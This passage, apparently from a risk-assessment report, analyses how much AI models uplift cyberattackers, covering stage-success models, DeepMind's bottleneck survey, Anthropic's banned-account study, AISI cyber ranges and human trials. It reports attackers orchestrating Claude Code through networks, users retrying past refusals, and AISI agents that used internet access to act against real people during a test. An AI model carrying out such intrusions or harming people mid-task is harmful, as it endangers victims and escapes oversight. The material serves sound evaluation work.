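The first part of the 2025 forecast has held up well. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September 2026 in AI-assisted attacks, which mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. The prediction about time to exploitation has less support so far. Among the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue, the share attacked within 31 days of publication was almost the same in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. However, that data ends before Artex appeared, and it covers only flaws with CVE numbers, so it would not show whether attackers were finding weak passwords or errors in one company's website faster.

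The NCSC took a sharper tone in early December with its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose summary said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". About a week earlier, it had stressed that the tools offered nothing new, but that November post was about frameworks that attackers were running with cheap open models or resold access. The December post was about the most advanced models, which attackers can connect to the same frameworks if they get access.

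## Which stage of an attack matters most when AI is assessed

An AI developer that wants to know how much a new model would help attackers has to decide which stages of an attack to test. An AI system that can exploit a vulnerability adds little if a free module already exploits it, even though exploitation looks like the hardest stage and so an obvious one to test. The system's help matters more in the stages that the module leaves to the attacker.

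### Multiplying the stages

The threshold model treated each stage as pass or fail. Giving each stage a chance of success instead makes it possible to calculate what an improvement is worth. If p1 to pn are the chances of completing each stage after completing the ones before it, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a low-skill actor has a module that works 95% of the time. They pick a suitable target 80% of the time, manage to move through the network 10% of the time, and get paid half the time.

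| | Picking a target | Running the exploit | Moving through the network | Getting paid | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module, no AI | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| AI makes the exploit certain to work | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| AI helps with moving through the network | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 11.4% |

Raising the packaged stage's probability of success from 0.95 to 1 increases the overall probability, P, by about 5%, while raising the weakest stage's from 0.1 to 0.3 triples it. A tool can at most make success at a stage certain, which multiplies P by 1/p, where p is that stage's original probability. This factor is about 1.05 for the packaged stage and 10 for the weakest.

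*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with estimates for real kinds of attack. One of its models covers established ransomware groups that attack small and medium-sized companies. The rates below are for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Estimated success rate | Largest possible gain |
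|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2 times |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Locking up the files | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Getting paid | about 30% | 3.3 times |

Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 3%. No stage stands out as much as in the invented example, and getting in is far from certain even for experienced groups. Getting paid has the most room for improvement, but AI may not be able to improve it much. The cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether a model that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some pointed out that payment often depends on the victim's policy. A low success rate therefore makes a stage worth testing only if AI could plausibly raise that rate.

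To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI would affect stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This is reasonable for a single stage, where AI could raise the success rate by at most 18% in relative terms, but gains multiply across stages. An attacker with an 85% chance at each of four stages gets through all four only 52% of the time, so an AI system that guaranteed success at all four would nearly double the attacker's success rate.

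### Direct and indirect uplift

Direct uplift goes to the person who uses the AI system. A beginner with a framework might ask a model why a module failed, which machine to try next or how to make money from stolen data. Coding assistants gave beginners on cybercrime forums little help of this kind, because these beginners already had ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues also think people overstate AI's role as a hacking instructor, because newcomers value the company and identity they find in these communities as much as the knowledge.

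Indirect uplift reaches people who may never use AI. A skilled person uses AI to produce new exploits or a new framework, which many others then run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer publishes 5 modules a year without AI and 15 with it, and that each module leads to 100 break-ins by people who couldn't have written it. The AI system then causes 1,000 extra break-ins a year. If it also directly helps 500 beginners break into one more network each, that adds another 500 break-ins.

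A trial that compared beginners with and without the AI system would detect the 500 break-ins but none of the 1,000, because both groups could download the same modules. The new modules also help beginners without AI do better in the next trial, so the measured uplift may shrink even though AI has made attacks more common.

The example assumes that users have time to run every new module. If they don't, they will run some new modules in place of old ones. The number of exploited flaws did not visibly rise after Project Glasswing, even though more exploit code became available, so the gain per module could be much smaller than the developer's output suggests.

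The skilled person in this example doesn't have to be a criminal. Hughes and colleagues argue that new kinds of exploit rarely come from the cybercrime underground, which lacks the money and research skills to develop them. Academics, security companies and governments produce most of them, and criminals adapt the results. Artex followed a similar path, if its developer's account of building it for authorised testing is true.

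Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme version of indirect uplift, the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which someone packages the services of a whole criminal gang into a product that one person can run. In the mildest case, which they call "Vibercrime", coding assistants make it easier to get into cybercrime but leave the business as it was. They found little sign of major disruption to the technical side of cybercrime, but their main sample ends in December 2025, well before Artex appeared.

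Testing only skilled users would also be a mistake. Across nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues found no consistent difference in how much AI helped low-skilled and high-skilled attackers. This is weak evidence, since they used AI models to simulate the experts for eight of the nine.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for "capability bottleneck analysis", which identifies the gaps in capability that currently limit attackers and examines how new tools might remove or shift them. Google DeepMind had already published a substantial attempt at this, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), in which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue that the main danger is that the cost of previously expensive attack stages will collapse. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks,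 as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

The basket draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group collected from over 20 countries. Attackers asked AI systems to research CVEs, write more persuasive scam emails, help with malicious scripts and find sensitive documents in stolen data. The records show what attackers wanted, but not whether the answers helped them.

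Rodriguez and colleagues combined the records with other data on past incidents and chose seven typical attack chains:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit
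- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for finding dangers early, but it means the selection can't show how much AI helps with an average attack.

To find out which stages cost the most, they asked ten offensive security experts at Google to price 13 major attacks from 2010 or later. The list included Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000. Two experts worked on every case. In seven cases both made estimates and compared them, and in the other six one made the estimate and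 the other commented on it.

Any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total cost counted as a bottleneck.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
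| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

One attack accounts for the largest dollar figure. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

Weaponisation, in which attackers prepare exploits and malware, was the most common bottleneck in the survey. The survey covered some of the most damaging attacks on record, many of which used custom-built tools. Its finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that packaging exploits moves the bottleneck to another stage, since an attacker who can download a working exploit doesn't have to develop one.

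The survey also differs from the product of success rates because it measures costs, which are added across stages. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, an average attack in the survey would become about 18% cheaper, while making installation free would save only 3%. But a stage that is cheap for a Google expert may be one where a beginner usually fails. Cost is therefore the better measure for assessing skilled attackers, who can complete every stage but have limited time and money, and success rates are better for assessing beginners.

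### The 50 challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues tested models on 50 challenges built by the security company Pattern Labs. The challenges came from a private library, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers during training. Some involved exploiting one machine, some required avoiding detection, and others simulated an attack on a network. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text within 30 commands.

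They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50. It solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The results by skill were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The last two figures probably rest on very few successes. The unrounded rate for exploitation is 6.25%, which could be a single success in 16 if each challenge counted once. The model often made small mistakes in its commands or kept trying generic approaches. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at avoiding detection because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. The differences may therefore reflect the format of the tasks as much as the stages of an attack.

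In their April 2025 summary, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa judged that models of the time were unlikely on their own to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also warned that existing tests often overlooked how attackers hide (evasion) and keep their access (persistence).

The judgement about capability is now out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though it had a smaller computing budget than later models. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and in 6 of 10 in a later one.

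The warning about neglected stages has held up better, and other assessors have adopted the idea of examining the whole chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapts the DeepMind team's diagram of the chain and concludes that AI systems can now help attackers at several steps.

The framework's central measure remains undeveloped. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to score each model on how much it reduces the cost of an attack, based on time, reliability, the skill required and how easily the model could repeat the work on other targets, but they published only solve rates and a chart of potential savings by stage. A solve rate doesn't measure how much money or time an attacker with existing tools would save.

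### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Records of misuse can show which stages attackers want help with. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

Most of the accounts (574, or 69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, mainly malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines in a victim's network. A beginner would most need help at this stage, but many of the users may never have got far enough to ask for it.

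Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 with three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the user's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and how much the user's way of accessing it allowed for automation.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences.

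Guru and colleagues added the parts of the score instead of multiplying them. If they had multiplied, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall, and Anthropic wants to catch such people early. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't replace the success rates in the product formula.

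The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted high scores as well. Technical skill and the number of techniques an account used were equally weak predictors. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

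They conclude that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". Their main example is GTG-1002, their name for the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source penetration testing tools. The agent explored networks, chose its next steps and used stolen credentials to get further into the networks. People set the direction and controlled the final extraction of data.

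GTG-1002 is a good example of uplift in the stages that a framework leaves to its user, since the tools were already free and the AI system supplied much of the judgement. It is weaker evidence for the general claim because ATT&CK had no category for orchestration at the time, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count how many of the other accounts relied on it. Building the system that connected the agent to the tools probably also took skill.

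Other people can then reuse such a system, and anyone can already download one called Artex. Orchestration may therefore soon no longer distinguish dangerous attackers from others. Guru and colleagues expect something similar, and warn that existing ways of judging attackers will fail once low-skill actors can run "expert-level harnesses".

The scoring may also have shaped the results. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken any correlation with risk. Guru and colleagues also say that activities such as moving through networks carry the highest risk weight in their scoring. If that means those activities directly raise an account's score, the 54 accounts scored high partly by definition.

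### What a sample of banned accounts leaves out

The way Anthropic selected the accounts could hide a link between skill and risk. Suppose Anthropic tends to ban people who are visibly skilled or doing something visibly dangerous. The unskilled people in the sample will then mostly be doing dangerous things, and the people doing less dangerous things will mostly be skilled. As a result, skill and risk will look less closely related among banned accounts than among attackers in general.

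The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, anyone whose activity it couldn't describe in enough detail, and anyone who used another company's model. For example, the group that attacked organisations with Cairn used Chinese models that did not refuse the work.

Selection also affects the trend over time. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, although they also saw more requests for help with activity inside victims' networks.

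Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, but it is even less representative because it presents the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Only one case, about illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved Anthropic's most capable models. Records like these show what attackers have tried, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such attempts are or what the newest models would add to attackers' abilities.

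### How one stage affects another

The product formula works even when the stages aren't independent, as long as each rate applies to attackers who have already completed the earlier stages. It gives wrong answers when someone measures each stage separately. Suppose an attacker has to get through two stages, with a 90% chance of success at each against careless companies and a 10% chance at each against careful ones. If half of all companies are careless and half are careful, the average success rate is 50% at both stages, which suggests an overall rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, because an attacker who gets past the first stage is probably inside a careless company.

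Anterola and colleagues found that multiplying the estimated success rates for each stage of a company break-in gave an overall success rate of 8.4%, but Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack 60% of the time. They call this sevenfold gap an open question.

Dependence between stages probably explains only part of the gap. Most of the stage rates match the ones Murray and colleagues estimated for criminals without useful AI, so the comparison is partly between people and a very capable model. The product of the stage rates also includes a 60% chance of getting in, while the simulation provides a fixed way in. Leaving out that stage raises the product to about 14% and narrows the gap to just over fourfold.

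A better result at one stage can also improve the next. Murray and colleagues cite reconnaissance, which they often treat as certain to succeed. An attacker can always learn something about a target, but good research leads to better phishing emails and a higher success rate later. The benefit of AI then appears at a later stage than the one where it helped.

The same applies to exploits. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, a better exploit always works and gives the attacker an administrator's access instead of an ordinary user's, which raises their chance of moving through the network from 0.1 to 0.2. Their overall chance of success then rises from 3.8% to 8%. A test that only checked whether the exploit ran would show an improvement of 5%, although the attacker's chance of success had more than doubled.

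These effects make it risky to test only one stage, even the apparent bottleneck. Tests of a whole attack capture these effects but don't show which stage caused a success or failure, so an assessor needs both kinds of test.

### When exploit writing is the right stage to test

The case for testing other stages depends on someone having already packaged the exploit. Newly disclosed flaws often have no module, and about two-thirds of the exploited flaws in Kenna's later data had no public code. Without a module, the low-skill actor in the invented example might have only a 5% chance of success at the exploit stage and 0.2% overall. An AI system that raised the chance at that stage to 95% would multiply their overall success rate by 19, far more than the tripling from help with moving through the network.

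Tests of exploit writing should therefore use flaws with no public exploit, such as recently disclosed flaws and those in obscure software. If a working module already exists, the model may reproduce it, and an attacker could have downloaded it without the model's help. Speed also matters because exploits are most useful while few organisations have installed the patch, and a model might produce one weeks before a module is released.

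AI could also make it less important whether a framework already includes an exploit for a flaw. The agents in the GTG-1002, Artex and Cairn attacks mostly ran existing tools, so AI has worked with frameworks more than it has replaced them so far. A model that could reliably write an exploit for any flaw it encountered would make a library of modules unnecessary. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, while its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. They propose tracking the two abilities separately, alongside tests of complete attacks.

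Skilled people should take part in these tests because they are the ones who can check a model's output, make it reliable and publish it for others. A useful result would include how many working exploits they produced, how quickly, and how easily a less skilled person could run them.

Skilled attackers can also do more with a new exploit themselves. Suppose an experienced intruder has a 60% chance of moving through a network, compared with the beginner's 10%, and the other numbers stay the same. Raising the chance of success at the exploit stage from 5% to 95% makes both attackers 19 times as likely to succeed overall. But out of 1,000 attempts, the beginner gains 36 successful attacks and the experienced intruder 216.

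## How AI uplift is measured and turned into a risk estimate

Many tests of AI models only measure how well the model attacks on its own, so they don't measure uplift directly. To estimate uplift for a low-skill actor from such a test, an assessor has to make assumptions about how that person would use the model and what they could have achieved without it.

### Isolated challenges

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find hidden text, as in Google DeepMind's 50 challenges. These tests are easy to score, but the Frontier Model Forum lists several problems with them. A model's training data may contain published solutions. The model is given an exact target, while a real attacker often doesn't know what to look for. Developers also give their models different supporting software, which makes their scores hard to compare.

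Some tests check whether an AI agent can use ordinary attack tools, including Metasploit. A model that passes can do some of the work a framework leaves to its user. But expert testers set up the tools and wrote the instructions, so it isn't clear how far a beginner would get with the same model.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

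The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a route its designers planted. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The run counts below come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and the times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

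| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of about 78% could still succeed in twelve out of twelve runs, but even that rate would be very high. AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

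Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

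A beginner with Metasploit would very probably have failed against Zero Energy, because it had no known flaw for a module to exploit. When the baseline success rate is close to zero, the beginner's uplift nearly equals the model's success rate, provided the beginner can get the model to carry out the attack.

AISI made that easier by switching off the models' safeguards. The range was also easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. It had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Gaining administrative control is a narrower goal than stealing data unnoticed or making money from it.

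Other limits mean the tests may understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model might improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The NCSC published its post on AI's "major step change" the same day. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. The NCSC expects defenders could detect such attacks, and does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

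Safety precautions may also lower scores in future tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test to match an attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls. An attacker has no such controls and can look up any public exploit, so a restricted test may understate what the attacker could do with the same model.

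### Choosing a baseline

A trial with human participants can measure uplift directly, for example by having beginners attack the same practice networks with different resources. The result depends on what the control group is allowed to use.

| Resources | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No outside help | 2% |
| Search engine and public exploits | 15% |
| The same, plus a standard framework | 30% |
| The same, plus a framework and an AI system | 36% |

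The AI system's uplift is 34 percentage points against a control group with no outside help, 21 against one with a search engine and public exploits, and 6 against one that also has an exploitation framework. Since anyone can download a framework such as Metasploit, the last figure is the relevant one. The AI group needs the same tools as the control group, or the result will also include the effect of different tools. Both groups also need the same introduction to the framework, because a real attacker could spend weeks learning it, while a beginner in a trial won't get much from it in an afternoon.

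By late 2026 the free tools include AI agents, so an assessor can measure either what a new model adds to the AI that attackers already have or what AI as a whole adds to conventional tools. If ten successive models each raise the success rate by three percentage points, starting from 30%, no single release looks alarming in the first comparison, but together they double the rate to 60%. One trial could measure both effects by comparing a group with only conventional tools, a group with an older model, and a group with the new model.

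The choice of targets affects a trial's results as much as the choice of tools. A framework makes a large difference against targets for which it has a working module and almost none against others. A trial should include both kinds of target and report them separately, since an average would depend mainly on how many of each the organisers picked.

A fair trial might recruit complete beginners and people who have general technical skills but no experience of attacking systems. Within each skill level, the organisers would randomly assign people to the control or AI group and give everyone the same number of hours. The main outcome would be the share of people who complete a whole attack. They would also record the furthest stage each person reached and the hours of human work, since a tool that only saves time can still increase the number of attacks.

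The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. If p1 is the control group's success rate and p2 is the AI group's, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

people. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 38% takes about 96 people in each group, and a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090. These numbers apply to each skill level separately if the trial is meant to compare beginners with more technical people.

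### Trials with human participants

In an early trial reported in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each volunteer first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The model gave no significant improvement over the internet alone. Internet access was a sensible baseline, but everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison.

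AISI commissioned a larger, randomised trial from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

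On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These estimates were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show whether the effects were real. If the control group's success rate was around 20%, confirming an 18-point gain would take about 192 novices, which is more than the trial's total number of participants across all skill levels.

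AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue. A packaged exploit, by contrast, removes one technical task without teaching the user anything.

Safeguards probably reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. An attacker with an unrestricted model of the same ability would have lost less time to refusals.

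*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some attempts used code written by AI models from mid-2025, and others used only the internet. People with the AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. Its interval, from 46% to 72%, includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

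The study also found that weaker participants gained most, with those below the 60th percentile closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because people who do badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better next time whatever tools they have. The baseline of internet access also left out any advantage from a standard exploitation framework.

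These trials tested chatbots and AI-written code from 2025, and their results soon became outdated. RAND later gave the same attack challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands and react to the results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened mainly to deal with stuck processes.

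Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. They add that script kiddies used to need a more skilled programmer's malicious code even to exploit known flaws, whereas an agent can now write such code on request. If so, an agent can supply an exploit for which no module exists. But no beginners took part in the new test, so it shows what the agent can do from simple instructions, not how many novices could use it successfully. The targets were also passive, and the researchers recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

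One agent used progress that another agent had already made on a target. An assessor who doesn't reset the test system between runs could therefore credit the later agent with the earlier one's work.

Competition results offer more data but a weaker comparison. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Hack The Box, the training company that published the results, found that AI-assisted teams had the largest advantage on medium-difficulty tasks (3.89 times), and that the advantage narrowed to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams.

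This appears to conflict with the larger gains for novices in the trials. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in ability or preparation from those that didn't. Directing an agent and checking its work may also require more skill than asking a chatbot for help.

The distinction between AI helping a person and replacing one may not last in practice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed an in-person contest and found that many teams meant to work alongside the AI but handed it entire tasks under time pressure. This suggests that a trial meant to measure human uplift can end up measuring the model's own ability.

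Volunteers may also behave differently from criminals. Records of misuse, such as Anthropic's study of banned accounts, cover people who intended harm, but they have no control group. These records can show which kinds of help low-skill actors ask for, but not how much further that help got them.

### From test scores to expected damage

A higher success rate matters more if many people attack often and each success does a lot of damage. Murray and colleagues combine these factors in a model of risk:

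expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, modest increases compound. If AI raised all four by 20%, expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The report applies the model to nine scenarios. In one, ransomware groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software. To estimate the number of such groups, the researchers started with 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of these groups attacked small and medium-sized companies, and that 40% of the groups attacking such companies both stole and locked up data. That left 32 groups, of which about 29% would get in by exploiting a flaw. The researchers therefore estimated that there were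 roughly ten such groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

They estimated that staff time would limit a group to about 150 attempts a year, while estimates based on past attacks and on the income needed to keep a team together were higher, at 350 and 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Ten groups would then make 2,000 attempts a year, and at the 3% success rate calculated from the same scenario's stages, about 60 would end in a paid ransom. Combining the lowest figures for groups and attempts gives a total of 75 attempts a year, and combining the highest gives 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but with a range this wide, the model is better suited to comparing changes than to predicting losses.

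All these figures describe a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. For each factor and each of five tasks, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

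This took up to 50 sets of estimates per expert for a single scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

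A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses. The researchers did this for two levels of AI capability:

- **State of the art** meant the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. They found only 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities.
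- **Saturation** meant a future model that could reliably solve every task in both.

State-of-the-art AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and saturation increased it further. Because models have improved so much since October 2025, the saturation results are probably the better guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools of the time might mislead or hinder attackers. But part of the fall was an artefact of how the model calculates averages, using the formula (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, if the baseline estimate of the number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a new estimate keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the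 limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10.

### Skill and uplift in the risk model

The scenarios cover five levels of attacker, from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the best cyber units of leading states. The finding that AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more has weaknesses besides the use of simulated experts. With nine scenarios, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance, so the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. The attackers also had different targets and methods, so comparing, for example, amateurs who send fake invoices with spies who target weapons makers can't isolate the effect of skill.

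Amateur phishing had the largest uplift at the 2025 level of AI. The number of attacks grew most in that scenario and in one where small groups steal data using passwords they have bought, neither of which begins with an exploit. AI therefore helped the least skilled attackers in the model mainly by letting them carry out simple attacks more often.

### Where a packaged exploit enters the model

A new module could change any of the four factors. In the ransomware scenario, it would have little effect on the cost of an attack. The researchers already counted free frameworks such as Metasploit in the baseline, and concluded that spending on tools did not limit the number of attempts. Attackers spent most of their time choosing victims, moving through networks and negotiating. A module would save little of that time, but an AI agent might save a good deal.

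The number of actors could rise more. The estimate of ten groups includes only the 29% that get in by exploiting a flaw. If a very good module led all 32 groups to exploit flaws, the number would more than triple. But the other groups were already attacking companies by other means, such as stolen passwords, so the increase would be partly offset by a decrease in other kinds of attack. Only people who previously couldn't attack would add to the total number of attackers.

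A module could also raise the 60% chance of getting in, and a flaw in a shared supplier's software could increase the damage from each success. An assessor has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If a better exploit lets a group finish more attacks because fewer fail, the assessor should count that gain in the success rate and not also in the number of attempts.

The model handles indirect uplift less well. The estimate of AI's effect should include people who run a module that someone else wrote with AI, but a baseline measured after the module's release already includes attackers who have that module. To attribute the harm correctly, an assessor would have to keep using the baseline from before the release or estimate which modules would not have existed without AI.

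The calculations also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers bypass its safeguards. That factor is hard to estimate from a refusal rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a persistent user, so the true figure could be much lower.

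### What company thresholds count

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum sees agreement on two dangers: AI that helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. The companies' wording varies more. Of the six whose thresholds the Forum listed in January 2026, only Amazon and Microsoft specified how skilled the person receiving help would be. The table covers three of the others.

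| Company and threshold | What the model can do | Help to beginners | Help to experts | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
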